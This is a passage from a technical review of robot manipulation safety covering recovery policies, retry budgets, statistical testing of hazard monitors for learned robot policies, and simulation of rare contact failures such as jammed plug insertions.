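Vats and colleagues' robot learns its recovery movements in simulation. The researchers run the ordinary controllers under varied conditions and save each state in which a detector stops them. The recovery policy starts from these saved states and learns by trial and error. At each step it can make a small movement, such as 2 cm in one direction, or hand control to one of the ordinary controllers. After a handover, the simulator runs the rest of the task, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The policy therefore learns when to hand over control as well as how to recover.

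Simulating the task each time is slow, so a faster version trains a classifier to recognise states from which the ordinary controllers will succeed. It uses the classifier only when at least 95% of the classifier's positive predictions are correct, and still simulates a random 20% of the cases where the classifier is confident.

The researchers trained recovery policies for picking and placing an object and for placing a box on an empty or cluttered shelf. They report that these policies recovered more robustly than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and they transferred policies to a real Mitsubishi Electric Assista arm without further training. In one example, a box had struck the shelf and slipped in the gripper. Waiting or returning to an earlier arm position would not have corrected the slip. The robot pushed the box against the shelf wall to straighten it in its grip,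 then placed it.

The method assumes that the detectors always stop the robot before a failure becomes irrecoverable. The detectors are hand-designed and respond to signs such as high force, slip or a dropped object. A policy that can only move the plug cannot repair a bent pin, so a detector must stop the robot before the pin bends.

### Comparing imagined futures

*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works without a failure detector by comparing up to three options at each decision: carry out the policy's planned chunk, move the camera and let the policy plan again, or regrasp the object at its present position. A world model predicts the scene 64 control steps ahead for each option, a second network estimates the progress, and the robot takes the option with the highest score. MAIA, by contrast, chooses only among chunks that the policy proposes.

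In five simulated tasks with a hidden or displaced object, π0.5 succeeded in 8 of 60 runs alone and 18 of 60 with ForkCast. The best fixed schedule of repairs succeeded in 13. The 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 24% for π0.5 alone and 20% to 43% with ForkCast, so the size of the gain is uncertain. An idealised version, which tried every repair in the simulator and kept the one that made the most progress, succeeded in 19 runs. Choosing better among the same repairs would therefore add little, and the system needs better repairs.

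Wen and colleagues tested sponge transfer and can insertion on two real Piper arms, running each task with a clear view and a restricted view. Success improved in all four settings, with 30 trials per method per setting. Training took 360 additional real-robot runs.

Each decision takes 1.4 s to compute. Turning the camera adds less than 1 s per movement, and raising the platform adds about 5 s. These delays are acceptable when a can has rolled away, but not when the force on a plug is rising. Progress in training is also measured as a distance, in most tasks between the object and its goal, so a plan that forces a misaligned plug closer to its socket could score well while bending the pins.

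### Calling a larger AI model

A robot policy can also get help from a larger AI model. Sun and colleagues connect π0.5 to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. A small network estimates the need for help from π0.5's internal features, the robot's state and the planned action chunk. In its training data, the need for help is defined as 1 − K/M. The network runs after every five actions and calls Astra when at least four of the last five scores exceed a threshold, or immediately when a single score exceeds a second threshold.

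Astra receives camera images, the instruction, the robot's state and recent history, and π0.5's proposal. It either returns control to π0.5 or issues 30 to 50 small corrections, after which it can continue or return control. When π0.5 resumes, it makes a new plan.

π0.5 alone succeeded in 191 of 200 runs of 40 simulated tasks, which left little room for improvement. With Astra, 195 runs succeeded. The system called Astra in 61 runs. Astra returned control immediately in 48 of them and acted in the other 13, of which 8 succeeded. Sun and colleagues also restarted π0.5 alone five times from each of the 13 states just before Astra acted, and it succeeded in 33 of 65 attempts. At that rate, π0.5 would have completed 6 or 7 of the 13 runs without help, compared with 8 when Astra acted, so the evidence that Astra rescued failing runs is weak.

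The calls also cut the average speed from 8.25 to 2.58 actions per second. The simulated scene doesn't change while Astra reasons, but a real robot would have to hold safely during that time.

The system in *Reasoning on Call* (Cen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) consults a large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, before critical contacts as well as after signs of trouble. A monitor estimates progress on the current subtask and triggers a review when progress falls, oscillates or stalls, or when the subtask seems complete. The system also triggers a review before the gripper closes on an object or releases one. The large model can approve the planned actions, shorten or correct them, take over, or change the next subtask.

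The tests on a real arm used the SO-ARM101, a small five-joint arm, in three long tasks with ten trials each. The policy alone succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, the policy with the monitor and a memory of earlier images in 17, and the full system in 22. In 900 simulated runs, adding the large model raised success from 63.7% to 98.1%. Most of the remaining failures on the real arm were difficult grasps that the model could not correct.

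Calling the slow model before contact is sensible, because a delay while the gripper is still open only makes the task take longer. But like ContactGuard's trigger, these triggers would not respond to a plug insertion, which would need a separate review just before first contact.

### A budget for retries

Each failed retry makes it more likely that retrying can't solve the problem. Suppose that 70% of jams come from a slight misalignment, which a retry clears 80% of the time, and 30% come from a bent pin, which no retry clears. The first retry has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance of success. If it fails, the share of misalignments among the remaining jams drops to 0.14 / 0.44, or 32%, so the second retry has a 25% chance. If that fails too, the third has a 7% chance.

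Let p be the chance that the next retry succeeds, d the chance that it causes damage, c the cost of the time it takes, C the cost of calling a person and B the cost of the damage. After damage, someone has to come anyway. Another retry is worthwhile if

pC > c + dB.

The left side is the expected saving from avoiding a call, and the right side is the expected cost of trying. In this invented example, C = 10, c = 1, B = 100 and d = 1%.

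| Retry | Chance of success | Expected saving | Expected cost of trying | Average total cost if the robot stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 10.0 |
| 1 | 56% | 5.6 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.5 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.7 | 2 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.1 | 2 | 7.1 |

The robot should retry twice and then ask for help. The second retry is only just worthwhile, and would not be if the risk of damage were 2% instead of 1%. If the damage cost more than 460 units, the robot should ask for help immediately.

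A third retry is worthwhile only if the penalty for calling the operator is about three times as high, for example because the operator is busy. A robot that followed the formula alone would take more risks whenever its operator was overloaded, so the robot also needs a fixed limit on retries.

Santhanam and colleagues limit the total number of steps in a run, including recovery. This prevents an endless loop but doesn't account for damage. In their door-handle trials, 15 of 48 recovery rounds succeeded, but the counts don't separate first rounds from later ones, so they give only an average chance of success. Setting a retry budget requires knowing how quickly that chance falls with each round.

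### Hidden faults, repeated harm and wrong diagnoses

Recovery can hide a fault that someone should repair. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 insertions a day, 10 of them jam, and two retries clear about two thirds of the jams. If a worn gripper pad triples the number of jams, the share of insertions completed without human help falls only from 99.7% to 99.0%, which is easy to overlook. Recording each time the robot starts a recovery makes the change obvious, because the daily count rises from 10 to 30. However, the accuracy of this count depends on the detector. In Santhanam and colleagues' test of individual images, about a quarter of the images that raised an alarm were normal, and motion blur set off many needless recoveries.

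A retry can also repeat the harm. If a robot has pressed too hard on someone's arm while washing it, a second attempt may hurt the person again, so the robot should not retry after such a contact. Rewind-IL sets no limit on recoveries. Its successful runs needed only 1.26 on average, but they involved towels and toolboxes rather than people. Zheng and colleagues describe each retry as clean and independent, which is reasonable when a person has moved an object and then stopped interfering, but not when a socket weakens with every jam. For parts like this, the robot should count retries per socket rather than per run, and reduce the force or change the angle each time.

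The most serious objection to autonomous recovery is that the robot may act on a wrong diagnosis. Some of Santhanam and colleagues' door-handle trials failed because the detector missed a collision with the handle, so no recovery began. *RESETTLE* shows seven failed runs without an alarm, and another case in which the robot approached a wine bottle instead of the drawer it was supposed to open. A robot that mistakes a bent pin for ordinary friction might push harder and break the socket.

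ForkCast compares predicted outcomes, so it doesn't need to name the fault, but a world model trained without examples of bent pins will probably predict the wrong outcome. It is better to start with an action that is unlikely to do harm under any plausible diagnosis. For a jammed plug, this means stopping the push, letting the force fall and withdrawing gently along the insertion axis. If the plug comes out, the robot can inspect the pins before it tries again. If the plug doesn't come out at low force, the robot should hold still and call someone.

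## What a test record shows about rare contact failures

A handoff or a recovery begins with an alarm, so neither helps when the monitor misses the hazard. The miss rate is hard to measure because dangerous contacts are rare, and most tests contain no more than a few dozen. A monitor that misses one hazard in five still has an 11% chance of catching all ten hazards in a test.

### The rule of three

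Suppose a monitor misses each hazard with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all n hazards in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after such a test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, a monitor that catches all n hazards in a test has a miss rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 hazards without a miss, the limit is 1%, because a monitor with a higher miss rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. In small tests the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is a little lower than 3/n. For ten hazards it is 26% instead of 30%.

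A similar calculation works when the monitor has missed some hazards. The lower end of an exact 95% interval for recall is the recall at which the monitor would have a 2.5% chance of catching at least as many hazards as it did. The upper end is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching that many or fewer. The following intervals come from the counts that Zheng and colleagues published for ContactGuard, the monitor that checks a grasp before the gripper closes.

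| Grasp | Failures caught | 95% interval for recall | Good grasps stopped | 95% interval for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 69% to 97% | 2 of 25 | 1% to 26% |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 85% to 100% | 7 of 28 | 11% to 45% |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 65% to 97% | 3 of 28 | 2% to 28% |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 55% to 91% | 1 of 25 | 0.1% to 20% |

The perfect result for the box is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 13%, using the one-sided limit from the rule of three. AutoIntervene called its operator in all ten runs with a lowered object, but it could still miss up to 26% of such cases. With so few trials, small differences between monitors mean little. A single-camera version of ContactGuard caught 21 of the 25 cup failures, compared with 22 for the multi-camera version, a difference too small to suggest that extra cameras help with cups.

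These intervals account only for chance, not for changes such as a new type of cup.

### Why 1 in 1,000 takes decades

A test must include about 3,000 hazards, with no misses, to show that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the monitor misses one, the test needs about 4,700 hazards, and if it misses two, about 6,300. Even a monitor that misses only 1 in 2,000 has a 22% chance of catching all 3,000.

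If one hazardous contact occurs in every 10,000 one-minute cycles, one robot would have to work nonstop for 57 years, or 30 million cycles, to encounter 3,000 hazards. A fleet of 500 arms, each running 4,000 hours a year, would need three months. A large manufacturer could do this, but only if all the arms kept the same software throughout.

The hazards also have to be independent. Suppose all 3,000 occur at 20 sockets, 150 at each, and results at the same socket have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the sample size by

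1 + (150 − 1) × 0.1 = 15.9,

which leaves the equivalent of about 190 hazards and a limit of roughly 1.6%.

Testing the whole robot for harm takes just as long. If a hazard occurred once in 10,000 cycles and the monitor missed one hazard in 1,000, there would be one harmful contact in 10 million cycles. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate takes 30 million cycles without a harmful contact. Measuring the miss rate separately saves time only if engineers can produce hazards on purpose, for example in simulation, and they then have to combine the two rates correctly.

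### When the policy and the monitor fail together

Multiplying a policy's hazard rate by its monitor's miss rate gives a reliable estimate of harm only if the miss rate was measured on hazards like those the policy causes. If a policy causes a hazard in 0.001 of cycles and its monitor misses 5% of hazards, the estimate is harm in 0.00005 of cycles, or 1 in 20,000. But the 5% may come from tests on jams that engineers staged in plain view, while the policy's own jams happen mostly when the plug hides the socket. If the monitor misses half of the policy's own jams, harm occurs in 0.0005 of cycles, ten times as often as estimated.

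Let h(s) be the chance that the policy causes a hazard in state s, and m(s) the chance that the monitor would miss it. Averaged over all states,

P(harm) = average of h(s) · m(s) = h̄ · m̄ + Cov(h, m).

The covariance is positive if the states that are hard for the policy are also hard for the monitor. In the example it is 0.00045, nine times the product of the averages. Engineers who build redundant software have long had the same problem. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call the assumption of independent failures unrealistic in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*.

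Monitors that use the policy's own features are especially likely to miss what the policy misses. Tang and Zhi compare scenes using the policy's visual encoder, and SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and VLA-FAIL also use features from inside the policy. If the encoder represents a bent pin and a straight one in the same way, neither the policy nor the monitor can distinguish them. ContactGuard has a separate encoder but still depends on camera images, so it can't detect a socket that is hidden from the camera. A force sensor provides a signal that doesn't depend on camera images.

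However, separate sensors don't make failures independent. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested a simulated car driven by a neural network. Its monitor used conventional software and a laser scanner that the network did not use. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 test scenarios. The table compares the second and fifth versions in a city with twice the usual number of vehicles.

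| Version of the driver | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

The fifth version drove more safely by itself but crashed more often with the monitor. After further training, the car got into fewer dangerous situations, but the monitor failed in a larger share of them. Combining the fifth version's own crash rate with the monitor's earlier success rate would have underestimated crashes by 39%, averaged over four levels of traffic. The simulated car was far less safe than any real one, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

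With plugs, too, retraining a policy could reduce the total number of jams while increasing the number its monitor misses. Suppose a policy causes 900 visible jams and 100 hidden ones per million cycles, and its monitor misses 5% of the visible jams and 50% of the hidden ones, or 95 in total. If the retrained policy causes 40 visible jams and 200 hidden ones per million cycles, total jams fall by 76%, but at the same miss rates the number missed rises to 102.

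Evaluating the policy and monitor as a pair therefore makes sense. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures. *Safety gain* compares the monitored system with the policy alone, *residual hazard* compares it with an ideal system, and *availability cost* is the performance lost by adding the monitor. In the table above, safety gain falls from 0.52 to 0.31 crashes avoided per km, while residual hazard rises.

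### What an intervention hides

In the earlier calibration example, 95 of the monitor's 1,090 alarms were real, and it missed 5 failures. Now suppose that every alarm stops the robot before a failure can occur. The log will contain 1,090 stops and 5 failures without an alarm, whether every stop prevented a failure or none did. The log alone is therefore consistent with any recall from 0% to 99.5%.

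An intervention makes it impossible to observe whether the robot would have failed without it, which statisticians call *censoring*. The number of hazards is also unknown as a result, so nobody knows which n to use in the rule of three.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain how to label such records for automated vehicles. If the monitor lets the vehicle continue, later sensor data usually show whether that was right. If it intervenes, analysts have to use a model and data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. For a jammed plug, that model would have to predict friction, which engineers rarely know.

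Analysts can attempt this only if the log contains the sensor data, operating conditions and software version for each decision. An error count alone is not enough. Salako and Muhammad show that records which don't separate misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

### Silent running and randomised intervention

In *silent running*, the monitor records its alarms but does not act on them, so the outcome of every run is visible. In the live test of ReAP, Terrosi and colleagues replayed each recorded crash with the monitor silent until 2 s before impact, then switched on its emergency braking to see whether it could prevent the crash. Without the silent phase, an early false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the dangerous situation.

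In the ContactGuard test, the robot paused after an alarm and then carried on. This is a reasonable substitute for an uninterrupted run if nothing in the scene moves during the pause. It would work less well when the robot is wiping a person's arm, because the person may move. AutoIntervene keeps running the policy in the background while the operator has control, which records the actions the policy would have taken but not their results.

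Silent running leaves the response itself untested, so it can't reveal any harm that a stop or a retreat would cause.

*Randomised intervention* tests the monitor and its response together. The robot ignores each alarm with a fixed probability q and otherwise responds as usual. The ignored alarms are a random sample of all alarms, so the number of failures that follow them, divided by q, estimates how many alarms were real. With q = 10%, the robot in the example would ignore about 109 of its 1,090 alarms. If 10 of those runs failed, the estimate would be 100 real alarms, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 180. Comparing outcomes after ignored alarms with outcomes after the others also shows whether the response does more good than harm.

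The experiment allows 10 failures that the monitor might have prevented. That may be acceptable for plugs and sockets, but not when an alarm could mean that the arm is crushing someone's hand, because the experimenters would be withholding protection just when they had reason to think the person needed it.

Near people, engineers can justify running a monitor silently only if it is an addition to the force limit and all other established protections, which must stay active. When those protections intervene, the record still doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, but engineers can at least count how often the force limit stopped the arm and how often the new monitor had given a warning first.

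### After a policy update

A retrained policy causes different hazards, so a miss rate measured with the old policy may no longer apply. The monitor may change too. Tang and Zhi rebuild AutoIntervene's memory with each new policy's encoder and recalibrate its thresholds on successful runs, which provide no new evidence about misses.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that using the old version's record as a starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old monitor misses either 1% or 0.01% of hazards, and both rates are equally likely. The new monitor misses 0.3% in the bad case and the same 0.01% in the good case, and it then catches 300 hazards in a row.

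A monitor that misses 1% passes such a test 5% of the time, but one that misses 0.3% passes 41% of the time, so the test is less able to rule out the bad case for the new monitor. The new monitor's expected miss rate after the test is 0.10%. An assessor who reused the old monitor's probabilities would calculate 0.06%.

Usually the improvement is itself uncertain. If the old system is known to fail with probability p, and the assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse, the expected failure rate of the new system before any testing can be as high as

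1 − (1 − p)c.

With p = 0.001 and c = 90%, that is about 10%, because nothing limits how bad the new system might be if it is worse.

Some old evidence can still count after operating conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged automated vehicle that moves from winter to summer conditions. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. Each further winter scenario adds less. They leave software updates to future work, so this ratio should not be applied to a retrained policy.

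A gradual update makes record-keeping even harder. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a fleet may run several versions at once during a phased roll-out. Counting all the versions' cycles as one system's would make the record look longer than it is.

### Is testing hopeless?

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability through statistical testing. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends such testing but also notes this difficulty, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains.

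The Bayesian reply is that a test adds to other evidence and doesn't have to prove everything alone. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor makes a limited statement, such as being 90% sure that the miss rate is at most y = 0.001. The method then considers every probability distribution that fits the statement and uses the one with the worst prediction. After n hazards without a miss, the expected miss rate is at most

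[0.9 · y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1 · z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.9 · (1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1 · (1 − z)ⁿ],

where z is the value that makes the result largest. Before the test, the limit is about 10%. After 300 hazards without a miss, it is 0.11%. The rule of three gives a 95% limit of 1% for the same test, which is a different kind of statement but a much weaker basis for using the monitor. Further testing then adds little, because the worst case still puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.001. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to robots because their operators will normally have only data without catastrophes.

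The Bayesian reply depends on where the initial 90% comes from. For conventional software it might come from formal analysis or a strict development process, though Littlewood and colleagues decline to endorse a claim based only on compliance with a standard. A neural network has no explicit design derived from a specification, and Terrosi and colleagues point out that this undermines the usual verification methods. The reply is therefore much more convincing for a simple force limit than for a learned monitor.

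In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that when tests may be correlated, a growing record of successes can eventually lower confidence in the system if initial confidence was too low. This is probably because a very long run of successes also suggests that the tests are repeating each other.

Another option is to require less of the learned monitor. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the case relies on an independent force limit to prevent injury, it may only have to show that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of hazards, which takes 29 hazards without a miss. The force limit then needs its own evidence, such as its performance level and contact measurements. The case must also address whether both could fail together. For example, a sharp tool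 might injure someone at a force below the limit while the monitor classifies the contact as harmless.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats the safety case as something to maintain during operation, with new evidence coming mainly from field data. When a safety indicator leaves its permitted range, developers may have to revise the argument. For a contact robot, a useful indicator would be how often the force limit stops the arm without an earlier warning from the monitor. Such stops should be far more common than injuries, so developers could detect a change in their rate much sooner than a change in the injury rate.

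Developers can also extend operation in stages, an approach for automated vehicles that Salako and Muhammad describe under the name "confidence bootstrapping". A simple model shows how far each stage can reach. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, the chance of t more cycles without harm after n such cycles is

(n + 1) / (n + t + 1).

After a million harmless cycles, the chance that the next 100,000 will also be harmless is 91%, but the chance for the next million is only 50%. The first stage has no test record to support it, so it has to be safe for other reasons, such as low force and an empty work cell. A policy update partway through resets the count of harmless cycles to zero, unless the developers can justify carrying over some of the old evidence.

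## Producing rare contact failures for testing

If a policy jams once in 1,000 insertions and each insertion takes a minute, collecting 300 jams takes about seven months of nonstop testing. In their survey of safe learning, Zhang and colleagues name the shortage of accurate data on failed and nearly failed contacts as one reason safety lags for VLAs. Engineers can get more examples by causing failures on a real robot, simulating them, searching for them with a program, or reading accident records.

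### Staging failures on a real robot

CRIA, the 2,852-run dataset used for MAIA, includes anomalies that people caused deliberately. For each of its 18 tasks, Qiao and colleagues recorded runs under human control, at least 50 successful and at least 50 with anomalies, and at least 50 runs by the policy π0.5 alone. The 1,817 anomalous runs contain 2,328 anomalies. Of the nine datasets that Qiao and colleagues compare, only CRIA has frame-by-frame anomaly labels, which let researchers check when a detector responded as well as whether it did.

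The 64% share of anomalous runs depends on how the researchers collected the data, so it doesn't measure how often a working robot goes wrong. The four insertion tasks have 600 runs, 200 of them successful human demonstrations. Only 60 of the 600 contain no anomaly, so at least 140 of the successful demonstrations include one. Brief misalignments and jams are evidently common even when a person inserts the plug successfully, and a monitor that stopped the arm at each one would interrupt most good insertions.

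In *REASSEMBLE* (Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues, 2025), operators used a force-feedback device to control an arm that picked up, inserted, removed and put down 17 objects, including pegs, gears and connectors. Of 4,551 attempts, 516 (11%) failed. Insertion failed most often, and during removal a misaligned gripper often made the part jam in its socket. The researchers use the number of failures to measure how difficult each action is. Their labels record whether an attempt succeeded but not when it began to go wrong, so the dataset is less useful for measuring detection delay. The failures seem to be genuine mistakes, but people made them, and a learned policy may make different ones.

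Staged jams can differ from the jams a policy causes itself. A person who feels resistance through the controls may ease off, while a policy with a stiff controller keeps pushing. Someone who plans to cause a jam may also approach the socket differently. A monitor could learn to recognise that approach instead of the jam, which would make its warnings seem earlier than they would be in normal use. CRIA's policy runs could be used to check for these differences, but Qiao and colleagues report MAIA's results by task, not separately for human and policy runs.

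Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 staged jams but only 12 of 20 natural ones. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on natural jams is 36% to 81%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The staged result would be a poor guide to the monitor's performance in service.

*Fault injection* avoids some of these problems by leaving the policy in control while engineers add a known fault, such as a shifted socket, a delayed camera image or a frozen force reading. Many of the faults that Grambow and colleagues staged were of this type. Varying the size of the fault shows where detection fails, but average detection performance then depends on how many faults of each size the test includes.

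| Socket offset | Jams detected | Share of natural jams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 60% | 70% |
| 1 mm | 90% | 25% |
| 2 mm | 99% | 5% |

In this invented example, a test with equal numbers of each offset would give 83% recall. Weighting the results by how often each offset causes natural jams gives 69%. Fault injection can measure recall for each size of fault, but engineers need records of normal operation to weight those figures.

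### How simulators approximate contact

In an ideal model of rigid contact, the gap g between two surfaces and the force f that pushes them apart satisfy

g ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, g · f = 0.

Two objects can exert a normal force f on each other only when the gap between them is closed. Friction in any sideways direction is at most μf, where μ is the friction coefficient. These conditions change abruptly when objects touch or start to slide, which makes them hard to solve for many contacts at once. Most physics engines therefore solve an easier problem. *CRISP* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplifications in common engines and their side effects.

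| Engine | Simplification | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| ODE, Bullet, DART | Friction limit with flat sides | Friction depends on the direction of sliding |
| MuJoCo, Drake | Relaxed link between gap and force | Sliding objects can glide slightly apart |
| RaiSim | Different correction to that link | Friction can point in the wrong direction |
| Isaac Sim | Contact solved through positions | Stability takes priority over exact physics |

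If a physics engine approximates the friction limit with four flat sides whose corners lie on the true limit, it underestimates friction between the corners by up to 29%. *CRISP* is a new engine that avoids such simplifications. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compares engines and proposes measures of their physical accuracy.

Simulator settings and the shapes used to represent parts also affect the simulated forces. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) simulates insertion with 192 rounds of position correction per step and a setting that suppresses false rebounds. These choices keep the simulation stable but also affect the force signal that a monitor would read. *QBIT* (2025), a benchmark for insertion, shows that the calculated force depends on how the software divides a part into simpler shapes.

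### Simulated and measured forces

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, had a robot finger tap a surface three times, in MuJoCo and on a real robot with a force sensor, using the same commands, starting position and controller settings. The simulated and measured forces differed by 5.3 N (root mean square), almost as much as the 6 N target they later used for each finger when gripping a box. The test covers only one finger and one sequence, and the root-mean-square difference also counts a correct peak that arrives late as an error.

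Kolbert, Chavan-Dafle and Rodriguez (2017), in *Experimental Validation of Contact Dynamics for In-Hand Manipulation*, pushed objects held in a gripper against fixed surfaces and measured the forces 250 times a second. In one example, a rigid-contact model predicted a steady pushing force of 6 N, close to the measured 6.2 N. But neither that model nor the MuJoCo simulator reproduced the force peak at the start of the motion. MuJoCo's force also rose too slowly because the researchers had to add damping for stability. Stiffer contact eventually made the simulation unstable. MuJoCo has changed since 2017, but the trade-off between stiffness and stability still matters.

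The real forces weren't fully repeatable either. They varied by as much as 20%, and the forces in three identical pushes differed by almost 2 N at some points, although sensor noise was only about 0.02 N. A simulator that produces the same force every time therefore makes normal contact look too uniform.

Realistic simulated motion does not prove that the forces are realistic. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, fitted three physics engines to 550 recorded tosses of an acrylic cube onto a table, with a measured friction coefficient of 0.18.

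| Engine | Best-fitting friction | Average position error, as a share of cube width |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5% |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1% |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9% |

Drake and Bullet reproduced the motion about equally well, one with roughly half the measured friction and the other with twice as much. The fitted friction value partly compensates for other errors in the engine, so it may be wrong for another task.

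These errors can mislead anyone who tests a monitor only in simulation. If the simulated socket has a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and the real one 20,000 N/m, a plug moving at 0.05 m/s reaches a contact force of 30 N after 300 ms in simulation but after only 30 ms in reality. A monitor that responds in 100 ms would pass the simulated test but be too slow for the real socket. If the simulation also lacks the initial force peak, a threshold that works in simulation may raise a false alarm at every real touch.

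### Why policies can transfer when thresholds don't

Policies trained in simulation can work on real parts. In *InsertAnything* (2026), policies trained entirely in simulation used fingertip forces to correct their motion during real insertions. This raised success and lowered peak forces when the estimated hole position was wrong. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes poor transfer partly to simplified shapes and missing stiffness and friction properties. It reports that, after the touch sensors were modelled and the motors calibrated, contact forces had similar distributions in simulation and reality as a robot hand rotated an object.

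This is good evidence that simulation can be accurate enough to train a policy. But a policy can correct its motion as new readings arrive, so it may succeed even when the simulated forces were somewhat wrong. A monitor with a fixed threshold can't compensate for such errors. *Factory* (2022) found that simulated forces in nut tightening fell in the middle of the range that people produce, but it warns that this doesn't guarantee transfer to a real robot.

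More detailed simulated signals don't always help. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), a policy that used detailed simulated touch readings did worse in real peg insertion than nearly all the alternatives, possibly because the simulated sensor was inaccurate. An earlier insertion study, *What, not how* (2020), excluded wrist forces from its simulated training because the simulator did not model them accurately.

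Simulation works well for finding logical errors and comparing designs. In *QBIT*, for example, insertion methods showed similar trends in simulation and reality, although the smoothness of the force depended heavily on the friction model. Alarm thresholds, detection delays and miss rates still need checking on real contacts.

### Importance sampling

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on ordinary insertions. *Importance sampling* runs difficult conditions more often than they occur in reality, then corrects for this in the calculation. Let p(x) be the real probability of condition x and q(x) the probability of choosing it in the test. Each harmful run counts with the weight p(x)/q(x), so

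P(harm) ≈ (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful runs.

Suppose 0.1% of real insertions have a large socket offset, but engineers use a large offset in half of 1,000 simulated runs. Each run with a large offset has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of these runs end in a jam that the monitor misses, and no other run does, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or one missed jam in 5,000 insertions. Ordinary random sampling would need about 500,000 runs to produce 100 missed jams.

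The estimate is unreliable if the engineers oversample the wrong conditions. Runs with a small offset have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so counting a single missed jam among them would make the estimate 11 times as high. The estimate also depends on p. If large offsets actually occur in 1% of insertions, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the error.

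O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tried this on driving in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They fitted a model of other drivers to recorded traffic, which gave them a basis for p, and estimated accident probabilities 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary sampling. Johansson and colleagues, whose filter simulates a box with uncertain mass and friction, instead chose the spread of these values to represent wide uncertainty. Their risk score can be useful for comparing plans, but it isn't an estimate of how often real boxes slip.

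### Adaptive stress testing and subset simulation

In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a small socket movement or an error in a sensor reading. It receives a large reward for causing the robot to fail and loses reward for unlikely disturbances, so it searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

If disturbances follow a bell curve, the penalty for a disturbance of z standard deviations is ½z². One disturbance of 3 standard deviations has a penalty of 4.5, while three of 1 standard deviation each have a total penalty of 1.5. If either would cause a jam, the program selects the three small disturbances, whose probability density is about 20 times as high. Engineers who test one large fault at a time could easily miss such a combination.

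Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it used fewer simulator calls. The method lists failures but does not estimate how often they occur, and an empty list may only mean that the search was too weak.

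*Subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 for the reliability of engineering structures, does estimate a rate. It divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂) × …

A suitable measure for a monitor is the highest force reached before an alarm. The engineers simulate 1,000 random insertions and keep the 100 with the highest force. They then make small changes to the conditions of those runs, accepting changes in a way that is consistent with p, until they have 1,000 runs again. If each of four steps keeps one run in ten, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. This takes about 3,700 simulated runs, whereas ordinary sampling would need a million to produce 100 failures.

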